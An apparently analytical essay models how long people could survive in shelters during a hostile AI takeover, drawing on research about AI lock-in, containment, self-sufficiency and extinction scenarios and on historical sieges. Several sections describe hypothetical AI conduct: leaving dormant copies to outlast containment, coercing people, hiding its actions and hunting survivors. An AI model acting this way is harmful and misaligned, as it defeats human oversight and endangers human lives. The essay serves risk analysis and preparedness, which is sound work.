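The rates below are invented to illustrate the effect of an unknown end date and are not forecasts. Suppose an adversary's control ends at a constant rate λ per year, the adversary finds a given shelter at a constant rate d per year, and the shelter's supplies last T years. The occupants succeed if control ends before the adversary finds them and before the supplies run out.

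The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+d)t). In the next short interval dt, control ends with chance λ dt. Adding this up from the first day to year T gives

chance of success = λ/(λ+d) × (1 − e^(−(λ+d)T)).

The first factor is the chance that control would end before discovery if supplies were unlimited. The second is the chance that either event happens before supplies run out. The results below use a λ of 5% and a d of 10%.

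| Supplies last | Control ends first | Adversary finds shelter first | Supplies run out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| 60 days | 0.8% | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 year | 4.6% | 9.3% | 86% |
| 10 years | 26% | 52% | 22% |
| 50 years | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% |

The chance of success here is close to zero with either a two-week stock or the 60-day stock reported for the Greenbrier. More supplies help a great deal at first, and a second year's worth raises the chance from 4.6% to 8.6%. But no quantity of food can raise it above λ/(λ+d), which is one third in this example. Even if the adversary never searched, so that d was zero, a 90% chance of outlasting it would require 46 years of supplies.

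Concealment, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the food supply grows. For a shelter with one year of food, halving the discovery rate d raises the chance of success only from 4.6% to 4.8%, because the food will probably run out before anyone finds the shelter. At these rates, halving d and doubling the food are equally good when the shelter has about ten years of food, and either raises the chance from 26% to about 32%. With more food than that, concealment helps more. With twenty years of food, halving d adds more than eleven percentage points, while doubling the food adds less than two.

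### What if nobody knows the rates?

People in a real shelter would not know λ, and the longer control lasted, the lower their estimate of λ should be. Suppose that λ is equally likely to be 9% or 1%, so that the average is still 5%. If control has not ended after ten years, the probability that λ is 9% falls from 50% to 31%. The occupants should then put the chance that control ends in the coming year at about 3.5%, and after twenty years at 2.3%. On the first day, the wait needed for a 90% chance that control will have ended is 161 years, compared with 46 if λ were known to be 5%.

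If an adversary is still in control after a long wait, that rules out fragile kinds of control, much as a long wait uses up the short-lived isotopes in fallout. But the dose rate from fallout keeps falling each day, while a year of waiting for an adversary to lose control may bring only stronger evidence that its control will last.

The occupants should also lower their estimate of d the longer they go undiscovered. If d is equally likely to be 18% or 2%, their estimate should fall from 10% to 4.7% after ten years. Someone who has waited a long time therefore has reason to think that the adversary is durable and that the hiding place is good, which are both reasons to stay while food lasts.

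### How much depends on the assumptions?

These rates probably would not stay constant. If an adversary was most fragile at the start, λ might be 20% a year for two years and 1% afterwards. With d still at 10%, two years of supplies would give a 30% chance of success, and ten years of supplies only 33%. If control instead weakened with age, so that λ was 1% for ten years and 20% after that, ten years of supplies would give a 6% chance and twenty years 27%. The same average rate can therefore favour either a modest stock or a very large one. The search could also change, slackening as the adversary lost interest or improving as it learned where people tend to hide.

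It is also doubtful that λ and d are independent, since an adversary strong enough to keep control would probably be good at searching. Suppose the adversary is equally likely to be weak (λ of 9%, d of 2%) or strong (λ of 1%, d of 18%). With fifty years of supplies, the overall chance of success is 43%, higher than the 33% in the table, but it is 81% against the weak adversary and 5% against the strong one. Beckstead, who puts runaway AI in the same class as alien invasion, expects that such hostile forces would have little trouble destroying the people in a refuge. In the model, that means a very high d, which no amount of stored food can offset.

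Building several shelters, as Carter did for presidential successors, improves the chance that at least one outlasts the adversary. With unlimited supplies and the original rates, that chance is 33% for one shelter, 63% for five and 73% for ten. It would be 98% for ten shelters if their fates were fully independent, but they all depend on when the adversary loses control, and if control lasts for a century, the adversary will probably find every one of them. The figures for five and ten shelters also assume that finding one gives no clue to the others, which would not be true if they shared a builder or a radio network.

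Larger stores may make a shelter easier to find, since more people have to dig the space, deliver the supplies and keep the secret. If going from ten years of supplies to fifty raised the yearly risk of discovery (d) from 10% to 20%, the chance of success would fall from 26% to 20%.

The model also treats λ as a fact about the adversary that people cannot change. In the RAND scenario, drugs arrive after a year only if enough people keep working outside. An AI system's control might likewise end because people were working to end it. If everyone who could do that work went into hiding, λ might fall towards zero.

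## Would a hostile AI's control last, and would it pursue survivors?

The waiting model treats the end of an AI's control and the discovery of a shelter as matters of chance, but both would depend heavily on the kind of AI. A system that relied on people to repair its power stations might lose control within months, while one that could maintain itself might stay in control for longer than any shelter could last. An AI's reasons for taking control would also affect whether it looked for survivors.

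### Why control could last a very long time

Human regimes end because rulers die, successors want different things, officers stage coups or foreign armies invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work that people can, could remove nearly all of these causes. They conclude that an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

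Software does not age, and computers can copy it exactly. The institution could store copies of its goals, and of complete AI systems that hold them, in many places. It could then compare the copies regularly and restore any that had changed. If it was unsure what the original goals required in a new situation, it could restart an early copy of an AI system and consult it. It could also fill every post with systems whose loyalty it had tested, which would leave nobody to stage a coup.

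An example with invented rates shows how well error correction can work. Suppose that each stored copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that the system repairs damaged copies every year by majority vote. With five copies, a majority would become corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years; with nine, about once in 80 million years. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it does not cover a faulty update that reaches all of them at once.

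Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what technology would make possible under demanding conditions. The institution must already have enough economic and military power to defeat any outsider, and it must know how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals it gives them. An AI that had just escaped human control might not meet either condition. It could copy itself, but if it wanted a more capable successor, it would have to make sure the new system shared its goals, a problem its own developers had failed to solve. Several AI systems might also share power and then fight. The argument makes very long control plausible for a system that is already dominant and can keep itself running, but it is much weaker for the first few years.

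### What an AI needs to keep control

Even an AI whose goals were perfectly preserved would need machines to run on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and other production, and power generation and distribution. An advanced system would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. If people could cut off what an AI runs on, they could end its control without outwitting it.

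Gruetzemacher's main distinction is between cases where regaining control of an AI is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. In the first, governments need a plan for containing the system, removing it and recovering. In the second, no response plan will help, so the only useful work is done beforehand, for example by giving people a physical way to cut the power, one that no software can override. Such measures could turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

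Stopping a hostile AI could do enormous harm. The mildest measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme affect at most one data centre, and the next level restricts networks, computing and robots more widely. The most severe measures shut down power and production, which would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher notes that nuclear weapons, or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, could cause such a shutdown. People might therefore need shelter from the attempt to stop an AI as well as from the AI itself. A fallout shelter would protect against part of that danger but would help little in a power cut lasting months.

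People would probably have the best chance of regaining control early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has broken away but still depends on computers that people can identify. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. If so, the AI's control is most fragile at the start, and in that case the waiting model favours a modest stock of supplies over a very large one.

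Containment might also end without removing the danger. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to restart once people relaxed their restrictions. Lifting the restrictions too soon would then put everyone back where they were before containment. The surest remedy is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the networks and computers altogether. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival, because once the AI went quiet they would be tempted to switch everything back on. Dormant copies would give people in a shelter another reason to distrust a quiet period.

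### How much does AI still depend on people?

At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain power stations and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build new data centres. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly could not do all this. She thought they might be able to within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

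The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to take much longer to become self-sufficient. In his debate with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His main reason is that human hands are sensitive and precise, and human bodies can heal and work for decades, so a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would be a poor substitute. He also points out that much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories is in the heads of thousands of workers rather than in textbooks. He thinks that if all those workers disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

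Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge, and a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might bypass conventional robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. That route is the hardest to assess, because nobody can measure progress towards a technology that a future AI would have to invent.

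Evidence from late 2026 shows that humanoid robot shipments quadrupled that year from a low base, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines were still in labs and showrooms. Industrial robots of all kinds are far more numerous, according to *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026). *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that humanoids have also reached car factories, but people still work faster there.

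An AI's survival depends most directly on data centres. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes trials in which robots swap cables and restart servers. One worker feared that robots could take over 80% of the human work (TechRadar, *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, 2026). Even if that proved right, people would still do the other 20%, and a data centre also needs electricity and spare parts from elsewhere.

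Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Without them, nobody would replace failed chips. If 5% of working chips failed each year, for illustration, half would be left after 13.5 years and a tenth after 45. The electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. An AI cut off from factories and repair crews would therefore fade as fallout does, whatever its goals, but the timing would be much harder to predict.

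However, an AI that needs people could still control them. Lee thinks that long before robots can replace everyone, an AI could in principle run a society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras. He hopes that people would refuse, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them. Cotra is particularly concerned about the point at which a few thousand would be enough, because an AI might then be able to coerce that many people or recruit willing defectors. Until then, workers would have power over the AI because they could strike or sabotage its equipment. People in a shelter would have no such power, unless they had taken essential skills with them.

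### Why would an AI kill people after taking over?

An AI that no longer needed people might still have no reason to kill them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt identifies three main ways people might die if misaligned AIs, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power.

The AIs might kill people to take or keep power, and failed attempts could also be deadly. They might expand their industry so fast that it destroyed the conditions people need to live, perhaps by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. Or they might actively want to kill people, for example because training had left them with strange preferences about humans.

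Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone by default if the AIs did not care about people at all, but that even slight concern might prevent this. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually use. An AI might spare people because it had picked up some concern for them in training, or because it expected someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it.

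He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that slight concern would not be enough at about 20%. The chance that the concern exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70%. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, if several AIs were racing to expand, or if an AI never got round to such a minor priority. It would also do little to restrain an AI that was killing people to win a conflict. His estimates below all assume that a takeover has happened.

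| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% |
| Taking or keeping power | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for taking or keeping power assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt concludes that extinction is about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so expected deaths are about half of humanity. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on his guess of an 85% chance that the AI would have slight concern for people. A reader who accepted the basic argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would lower the chance that concern exists and is sufficient from about 70% to about 10%.

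Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is also much more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An indifferent AI would use the energy in living things and in the sun, and people would die. It would also have a reason to kill them because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another that might rival it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

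Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that killing everyone would gain an AI very few extra resources, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the total, so even a weak preference for or against human survival could determine whether it did so. He thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which gaining a few days could decide who wins. Another reply to Soares pointed out that an advanced AI society would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every human.

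The reply about guards is persuasive for a very powerful AI, because surveillance would take few of its resources. It is less persuasive for an AI that has only just won, which might find killing people easier than guarding them. The reply also applies mainly to people the AI knows about. A hidden group would be the only one without guards, so even an AI willing to tolerate people might want to find and inspect its shelter.

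### Could an AI reach everyone?

Even an AI that wanted to kill everyone might fail. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction. Vermeer also describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

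The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack with several pathogens might come closer to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would then have to find these groups and kill them in some other way, which RAND calls follow-up actions. By Vermeer's figures, it would have to kill about 99% of the 800,000 survivors to prevent recovery. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI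 could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not say whether this was likely but could not rule it out.

The third scenario involved deliberately heating the planet. A few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable for people, and the gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team accepted this as an extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, although they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to produce the gases on a large scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

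The RAND team concluded that in every scenario an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions. Operating without maintainers is especially important for shelters, because any follow-up action would come after most workers had died. The Sociable reports that the team thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down by then.

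RAND's report acknowledges that considering its scenarios separately may understate the danger. A disease might not have to kill as many people if nuclear weapons then struck where survivors gathered. A small population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A shelter built for one type of attack could therefore fail against a combination, for example if an explosion cracked the seals that kept a pathogen out.

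The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, made a more basic criticism. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that a future AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also argues that RAND looked at events in the wrong order, because conquerors rarely kill everyone in order to win. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control first, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

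One reader replied that the Observatory had not described a concrete method, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The Observatory answered that control makes killing easier because a ruler can order some people to kill others. It added that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry. The Observatory conceded that its scenario was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

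The Observatory's point about time seriously weakens RAND's reassurance. An AI that still needed people could keep them working while it built robots to replace them, and then turn to the survivors. But it would have to keep control for years, and workers could resist during that time. The Rotterdam example is also less alarming than it looks, because most of the Dutch expected to survive the occupation when they surrendered. That occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated the occupiers, but an AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside power.

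*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why scattered survivors would all fail to adapt, which the Observatory does only in general terms. Even if some people survived, they could still be permanently disempowered. RAND's findings give some reason to think that people in remote shelters could survive a sudden attack, but little reason to expect that they could regain control afterwards.

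### What would each kind of AI mean for a shelter?

If an AI tolerated people, the takeover itself would be the most dangerous period. Greenblatt thinks fighting and other takeover measures could kill most people or almost nobody. A shelter with enough food for a few months or a year might protect its occupants from nuclear attack, disease and the collapse of food supplies. Staying hidden after that could do more harm than good, because the occupants would use up their stores and might attract more suspicion than if they had come out early. The AI could also stop tolerating people later, perhaps when it no longer needed workers.

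An AI that ignored people could still kill them. If its industry heated the planet or changed the air, hiding and waiting would both be useless. About 95% of a greenhouse gas with an average lifetime of 1,000 years would still be in the air after 50 years, whereas cobalt-60 would have lost more than 99.8% of its radioactivity by then.

Depth would help for a while, because heat moves slowly through rock. By a rough calculation for typical rock, a shelter 50 metres down would warm by about 5% of any rise in surface temperature after ten years, and by 37% after fifty. But hot outside air would enter through the vents immediately, and the occupants' heat would build up if the vents were closed. They would need powered cooling and closed life support, which recycles air and water inside a sealed space. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with slight concern for people might keep them alive in a shelter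 while it destroyed the biosphere. The occupants would then depend completely on the AI to run their life support.

Another AI might leave small groups alone but stop anyone from rebuilding. Its reason could be the one Soares raises, that people might create a rival superintelligence, which would make a chip factory a possible threat but not a village without electricity. The occupants of a shelter could then come out fairly soon and farm, provided they avoided radio transmitters, large power supplies and anything else the AI was watching for. They would need seeds, tools and the skills to live simply more than years of stored food. They might survive for generations, but the AI would prevent the recovery that a refuge is meant to support. Laboratories and computer archives would be valuable in a refuge after a pandemic, but here they could put the occupants in danger.

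An AI that hunted people would be the worst case for any shelter. Greenblatt considers an active wish to kill fairly unlikely, but an AI whose control was not yet secure could hunt survivors because it feared them. It would have less reason to fear them as it grew stronger, so the search might ease after a few years. An AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself would not have that reason to stop. A shelter might therefore outlast a frightened AI's search but not a malicious one's, and the occupants would have no reliable way to know which they faced.

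Such an AI could use people to search for survivors without waiting for better robots. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI, but most of the machines now in factories would be useless for searching a hillside. An AI in control could order people to search or offer them food in return for information. It could also study building permits, satellite images, fuel deliveries and old bank records. Many shelters would have left traces in all of these, and the builders, suppliers and neighbours who knew about them might still be alive.

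## What does an enemy who stays do to people in a shelter?

No AI system has ever besieged a shelter. The closest evidence comes from wars in which people held out or hid underground while an enemy stayed above them.

### Adzhimushkay: cutting off water and air

In May 1942 German forces drove the Soviet army out of Kerch, at the eastern end of Crimea. About 13,000 soldiers and civilians who could not cross the strait in time took cover in limestone quarries at Adzhimushkay, a suburb of the city. About 10,000 were in the larger quarry, which had more than eight kilometres of passages under nine or ten metres of rock. The rest were in a smaller one nearby. The siege lasted 170 days.

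Assaults and shelling achieved little, according to Акіменко's *Незламність українського народу під час оборони Аджимушкайських каменярень*, a Ukrainian conference paper that draws on Vsevolod Abramov's history of the siege. The Germans did better by attacking the water supply. All the wells were outside the quarries, so the defending soldiers had to fight their way to them, and many died in each attempt. The Germans then filled the wells with wrecked equipment and corpses. Inside the quarries, teams sucked moisture out of the limestone and collected it in flasks. One person could gather up to 800 millilitres in two hours. Even at that rate, supplying 10,000 people with a quart a day would have taken about 2,000 people working twelve-hour shifts. At the end of May the defenders tunnelled sideways to reach the blocked wells from below, which helped a great deal. They also dug their own well,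 at least 14 metres deep.

The quarries contained the stock of a military shop, and cavalrymen who joined the garrison in late May slaughtered their horses for meat. By late June people were digging up the buried hides, bones and hooves to make soup. Bread ran out in July. By September the daily ration was 150 grams of sugar and 20 grams of thin soup, or about 600 calories. That was slightly less than the American shelter ration, which was meant to last only two weeks.

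The Germans also attacked people in the quarries with smoke or gas. Акіменко dates the first gas attack to 25 May, but historians dispute what the Germans used. During the war, Time reported that the Red Army accused Germany of using gas in the Kerch campaign and that Berlin denied it. A German general proposed using an irritant gas on people hiding in such places, but his superiors refused. Survivors of the quarries nevertheless described gas attacks. In 1973 an expedition found half-burnt smoke bombs there but no proof of poison gas. Dense smoke can suffocate people in a closed passage, so the attacks could have been deadly even without poison gas.

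In late September the Germans set off large explosions at the entrances, and organised resistance almost stopped. On 30 October they entered the quarries and captured the survivors. The usual figure is 48, though some estimates are as high as 300.

Nobody had prepared the quarries for a siege, so they are poor evidence of how long a well-stocked bunker could last. They are better evidence of how a besieger can win. The Germans didn't have to break through the rock, because the people under it needed water, food and air.

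### Azovstal: Cold War shelters in a long siege

The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, a Ukrainian port, had purpose-built shelters. Holod's *The heart of the war* (2022) reports that the plant had 36 of them from Soviet times, with room for 12,000 people, and that its director believed five could withstand a nuclear strike. Managers cleared the tunnels after war broke out in the region in 2014, and stocked them with food and water a week before Russia invaded in February 2022.

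More than 4,000 employees and relatives were living in the shelters of Mariupol's steel mills early in the siege, according to *With 4,000 staff in bunkers, Ukraine's steel mills are a war zone*. By 20 April, President Zelensky said about 1,000 civilians were at Azovstal. About 3,000 Ukrainian fighters were with them, and Time describes the fighters as surrounded by some 20,000 Russian troops.

One evacuee told DW, in *Azovstal eyewitness recounts her ordeal*, that the bunkers had only enough food for a few days, because nobody in the 1960s had expected people to live in them for long. Some groups lasted longer because few people shared their shelters. An electrician interviewed by Holod lived with 42 other people in a space built for 300. They made one soup a day from two ration packs, and had hot water for breakfast and supper. With 300 people inside, the same food would have lasted a seventh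 as long.

Everything else had to come from outside. In another shelter, a 62-year-old man ran home at five or six in the morning, when the shelling usually paused, to fill a bag with tinned food from his barn. People collected rainwater under fire once their stored water ran out. Three times in two months, men carried sacks of toilet waste away from the entrance while shells landed around them. These trips became harder as the bombardment grew heavier, and DW's evacuee and the people with her stopped going outside around 20 April.

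Most of the shelters survived, although one resident told the Museum of Civilian Voices that air strikes had destroyed some bunkers and that people from them arrived in hers at night. On 21 April President Putin called off a planned assault, but the bombing continued. Axios reported in *Putin orders Russian forces not to storm Mariupol holdout* (2022) that he saw no need to "crawl underground" and ordered his troops to seal off the plant so tightly that a fly could not get through. WHYY's *Putin tries to claim Mariupol win but won't storm holdout* suggested that Russian officials might be hoping to wait until the defenders ran out of food or ammunition.

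Ukraine tried to break the blockade by air. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Daring Helicopter Missions Into Russian-Occupied Mariupol* describes seven missions, which brought in weapons, food, medicine and 72 more fighters. The first, on 21 March, surprised the Russians. On the second, a few days later, a missile went through one helicopter's engine without exploding. Russian forces shot down helicopters on the fifth and seventh missions, and destroyed another that came to the rescue. A Ukrainian general said the flights worked until news of them spread and Russia strengthened its air defences. The Associated Press also found that each flight was riskier than the last.

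The Russians could also make the defenders reveal their positions. A volunteer who arrived on one of the later flights told Time that he fired at a small group of Russian soldiers on his first morning. His comrades told him he shouldn't have, because the Russians used such groups as bait and then shelled any position that shot at them. Sharing a site with soldiers was dangerous for civilians too. The electrician left with his family on 4 April, after Ukrainian troops began firing from the building next to his bunker.

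The siege ended through negotiation. The United Nations and the Red Cross persuaded Russia to hold its fire while some of the civilians got out, according to Michigan Public's *Evacuees from Mariupol describe how they survived inside the Azovstal steel plant* (2022). The organised evacuation lasted from 30 April to 7 May. Ukraine's leaders then told the remaining fighters to save their lives. By the time the last of them surrendered on 20 May, twelve weeks after the invasion began, medical staff had been amputating limbs without painkillers. Russia's defence ministry counted 2,439 prisoners, The Japan Times (2022) reported.

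### What does depth protect?

A fixed shelter needs an air intake, a water source and an entrance, and once stocks run low, someone has to go out for more. An enemy can attack any of these without breaking the walls. Thicker walls and greater depth don't protect the water source or supply trips, and they help the air supply only if the intake is as well protected as the rooms.

The American attack on Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, shows how much this matters even under a mountain. Estimates usually put the plant's halls 80 to 90 metres down. On 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on it, each weighing about 30,000 pounds. A common estimate is that one of these bombs can penetrate about 60 metres of earth, and it would penetrate less through hard rock, so a single bomb probably could not have reached the halls.

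General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the plan four days later. The aircraft aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which the Iranians had covered with concrete in the days before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb was to remove the cover, the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare. Caine said one officer had studied the site for more than 15 years.

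The damage was hard to measure. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected very serious damage at Fordow because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration, but his inspectors had no access to the halls in the months that followed.

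Depth still ruled out an attack from the air by almost every country except the United States, and it probably kept the roof from being crushed. But it did not keep the plant secret, since the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly in 2009, before it was operating. People can tolerate much more vibration than a centrifuge can, but a blast inside a shelter could kill them. If an attack only wrecked the shafts and blocked the tunnels, the people inside might survive it and then run out of air.

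### Priest's Grotto: staying hidden

The people at Adzhimushkay and Azovstal were under attack because the enemy knew where they were. Several Jewish families in what is now western Ukraine survived underground mainly by hiding.

They came from the area around Korolivka, where the Germans were killing Jewish residents or forcing them into a ghetto in nearby Borshchiv. In the autumn of 1942 some of the families moved into Verteba, a large gypsum cave. It was a poor refuge because local people knew it well, it had little water, and smoke from cooking fires lingered in the passages. In the spring of 1943 Germans found the hiding place and caught several people. The others escaped through a second exit.

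That May, 38 people went into Priest's Grotto, a few miles away. Its only natural entrance, in a sinkhole in a field, led to a maze. Cavers have since mapped more than 140 kilometres of it. The cave had lakes of fresh water and enough airflow for small fires. The families stayed for 344 days.

The families still needed food and fuel, so men climbed out at night for grain, potatoes, paraffin and firewood. They ground the grain on a millstone underground. To save food and light, the families spent most of each day asleep. Local people learned of the hiding place and at one point blocked the entrance with earth and stones, so the families had to dig another way out. They finally left in April 1944, after the Soviet army had driven the Germans from the area.

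The families had several advantages over people in a purpose-built bunker. The cave was natural, so there were no builders to question and no heaps of excavated soil. It supplied its own water and air. The occupiers were also fighting a war and did not search the whole maze. But we know this story because the families survived. Many other Jewish people in the region hid in cellars, forests and holes in the ground, and those whom the Germans or their helpers found could leave no account. The families' survival therefore shows that hiding for a year was possible, but gives little evidence of how likely it was.

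### How small risks add up

Each time people leave a hidden shelter at night for supplies, a searcher might see them or follow them home. If each trip has an independent chance p of leading to discovery, the chance of remaining unfound after n trips is (1 − p)^n. The figures below are illustrative.

| Chance of discovery per trip | Trips | Still unfound after 1 year | Still unfound after 10 years |
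|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Weekly | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1% | Monthly | 89% | 30% |
| 2% | Monthly | 78% | 9% |
| 0.1% | Weekly | 95% | 59% |

With a 1% risk of discovery on each weekly trip, a group has a 59% chance of staying hidden for a year, but only about a 0.5% chance of staying hidden for ten. This corresponds to a discovery rate of 52% a year, about five times the rate assumed in the earlier waiting model. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years, the group would have to reduce the risk to about one in 5,000 per trip.

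If people go out monthly instead of weekly and the risk per trip stays at 1%, their chance of lasting ten years rises from 0.5% to 30%. But they have to bring back about four times as much each month, so they may need more carriers or several journeys. If that doubles the risk to 2%, the chance drops to 9%, which is still much better than with weekly trips.

The risk may also change over time. At Azovstal, Russian forces learned from each flight, so the later ones were much more dangerous. People who go out regularly wear paths and form habits that a patient observer can learn. But they also gain experience and might get better at avoiding notice. Discovery is not always fatal, as the blocked entrance at Priest's Grotto shows, but it would be much more dangerous if the searcher could call in an army.

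People with a large store of food need fewer trips outside, but other needs can still force them out. People sheltering at Azovstal went outside to fetch water, get rid of waste and find out what was happening. A shelter that recycled its water and waste would remove two of those reasons, but people would still have reason to leave for news or in a medical emergency.

### How do searchers find underground sites?

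Most shelters leave traces on the surface, so searchers rarely need to see through the ground. Builders have to put the soil and rock they dig out somewhere, and they need roads, concrete and power. Analysts can see the construction in archived satellite images years after grass has covered it. An occupied shelter also has to get rid of heat, and the air it releases may be warmer or damper than the air around it. Generators add exhaust and noise, deliveries leave tracks, and radio transmissions can give away their source.

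People and paperwork can reveal even a well-hidden site. The bunker under the Greenbrier hotel stayed officially secret for three decades, until a *Washington Post* reporter exposed it in 1992 with the help of people who knew about it. American intelligence found Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan by tracking one of his couriers. The house had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. These precautions hid some evidence from the searchers, but they also looked odd for a house of that size.

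Direct detection is much harder. Ground-penetrating radar may reach only a few metres in wet clay, though considerably further in dry rock. Instruments that measure small changes in gravity work best close to a large, shallow cavity. Listening devices can pick up digging or machinery, but not a group of people sitting still. South Korea, which has strong reasons to look, found four North Korean tunnels under the border between 1974 and 1990, at least one of them through a defector's information. Nobody outside North Korea can be sure whether there are others.

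False alarms also slow a search. Suppose a region has a million places that might conceal a shelter, such as caves, cellars and mines, and ten of them do. A sensor that wrongly flags 1% of the empty places would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If checking each one took a day, a single search party would need about 27 years, but a thousand parties would need only ten days. Camouflage therefore works mainly by adding to the work of searching, and it offers much less protection against an adversary with many searchers.

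It also matters whether the searchers know anyone is there. The Germans had to search thousands of square kilometres of countryside for the families in the caves near Korolivka, and might reasonably have stopped looking. But someone who found a receipt for a bunker's air filters would know what to look for and roughly where.

### One deep bunker or many small groups?

A deep bunker can shield people from fallout, filter out pathogens and store the seeds, medicines and books that a refuge needs for recovery. It is also expensive, leaves records and puts everyone behind the same few openings. Many small groups could instead scatter across remote places and live with simple tools and no electricity, giving off little heat and no radio signals. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who never had more than three companions, evaded capture on a Philippine island for 29 years after the Second World War.

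An example with invented rates shows the trade-off. Suppose a bunker holds 1,000 people and has a 5% chance of discovery each year, and discovery kills everyone inside. After ten years, the chance that it is still undiscovered is about 60%, so on average about 600 people survive. Now suppose the same 1,000 people live in 50 groups of 20, and each group has a 10% chance of discovery each year because it has to forage and farm in the open. On average, only about 350 people survive. But if the discovery of one group doesn't affect the chance of discovering another, the chance that all the groups are lost is less than one in a billion, compared with 40% for the bunker.

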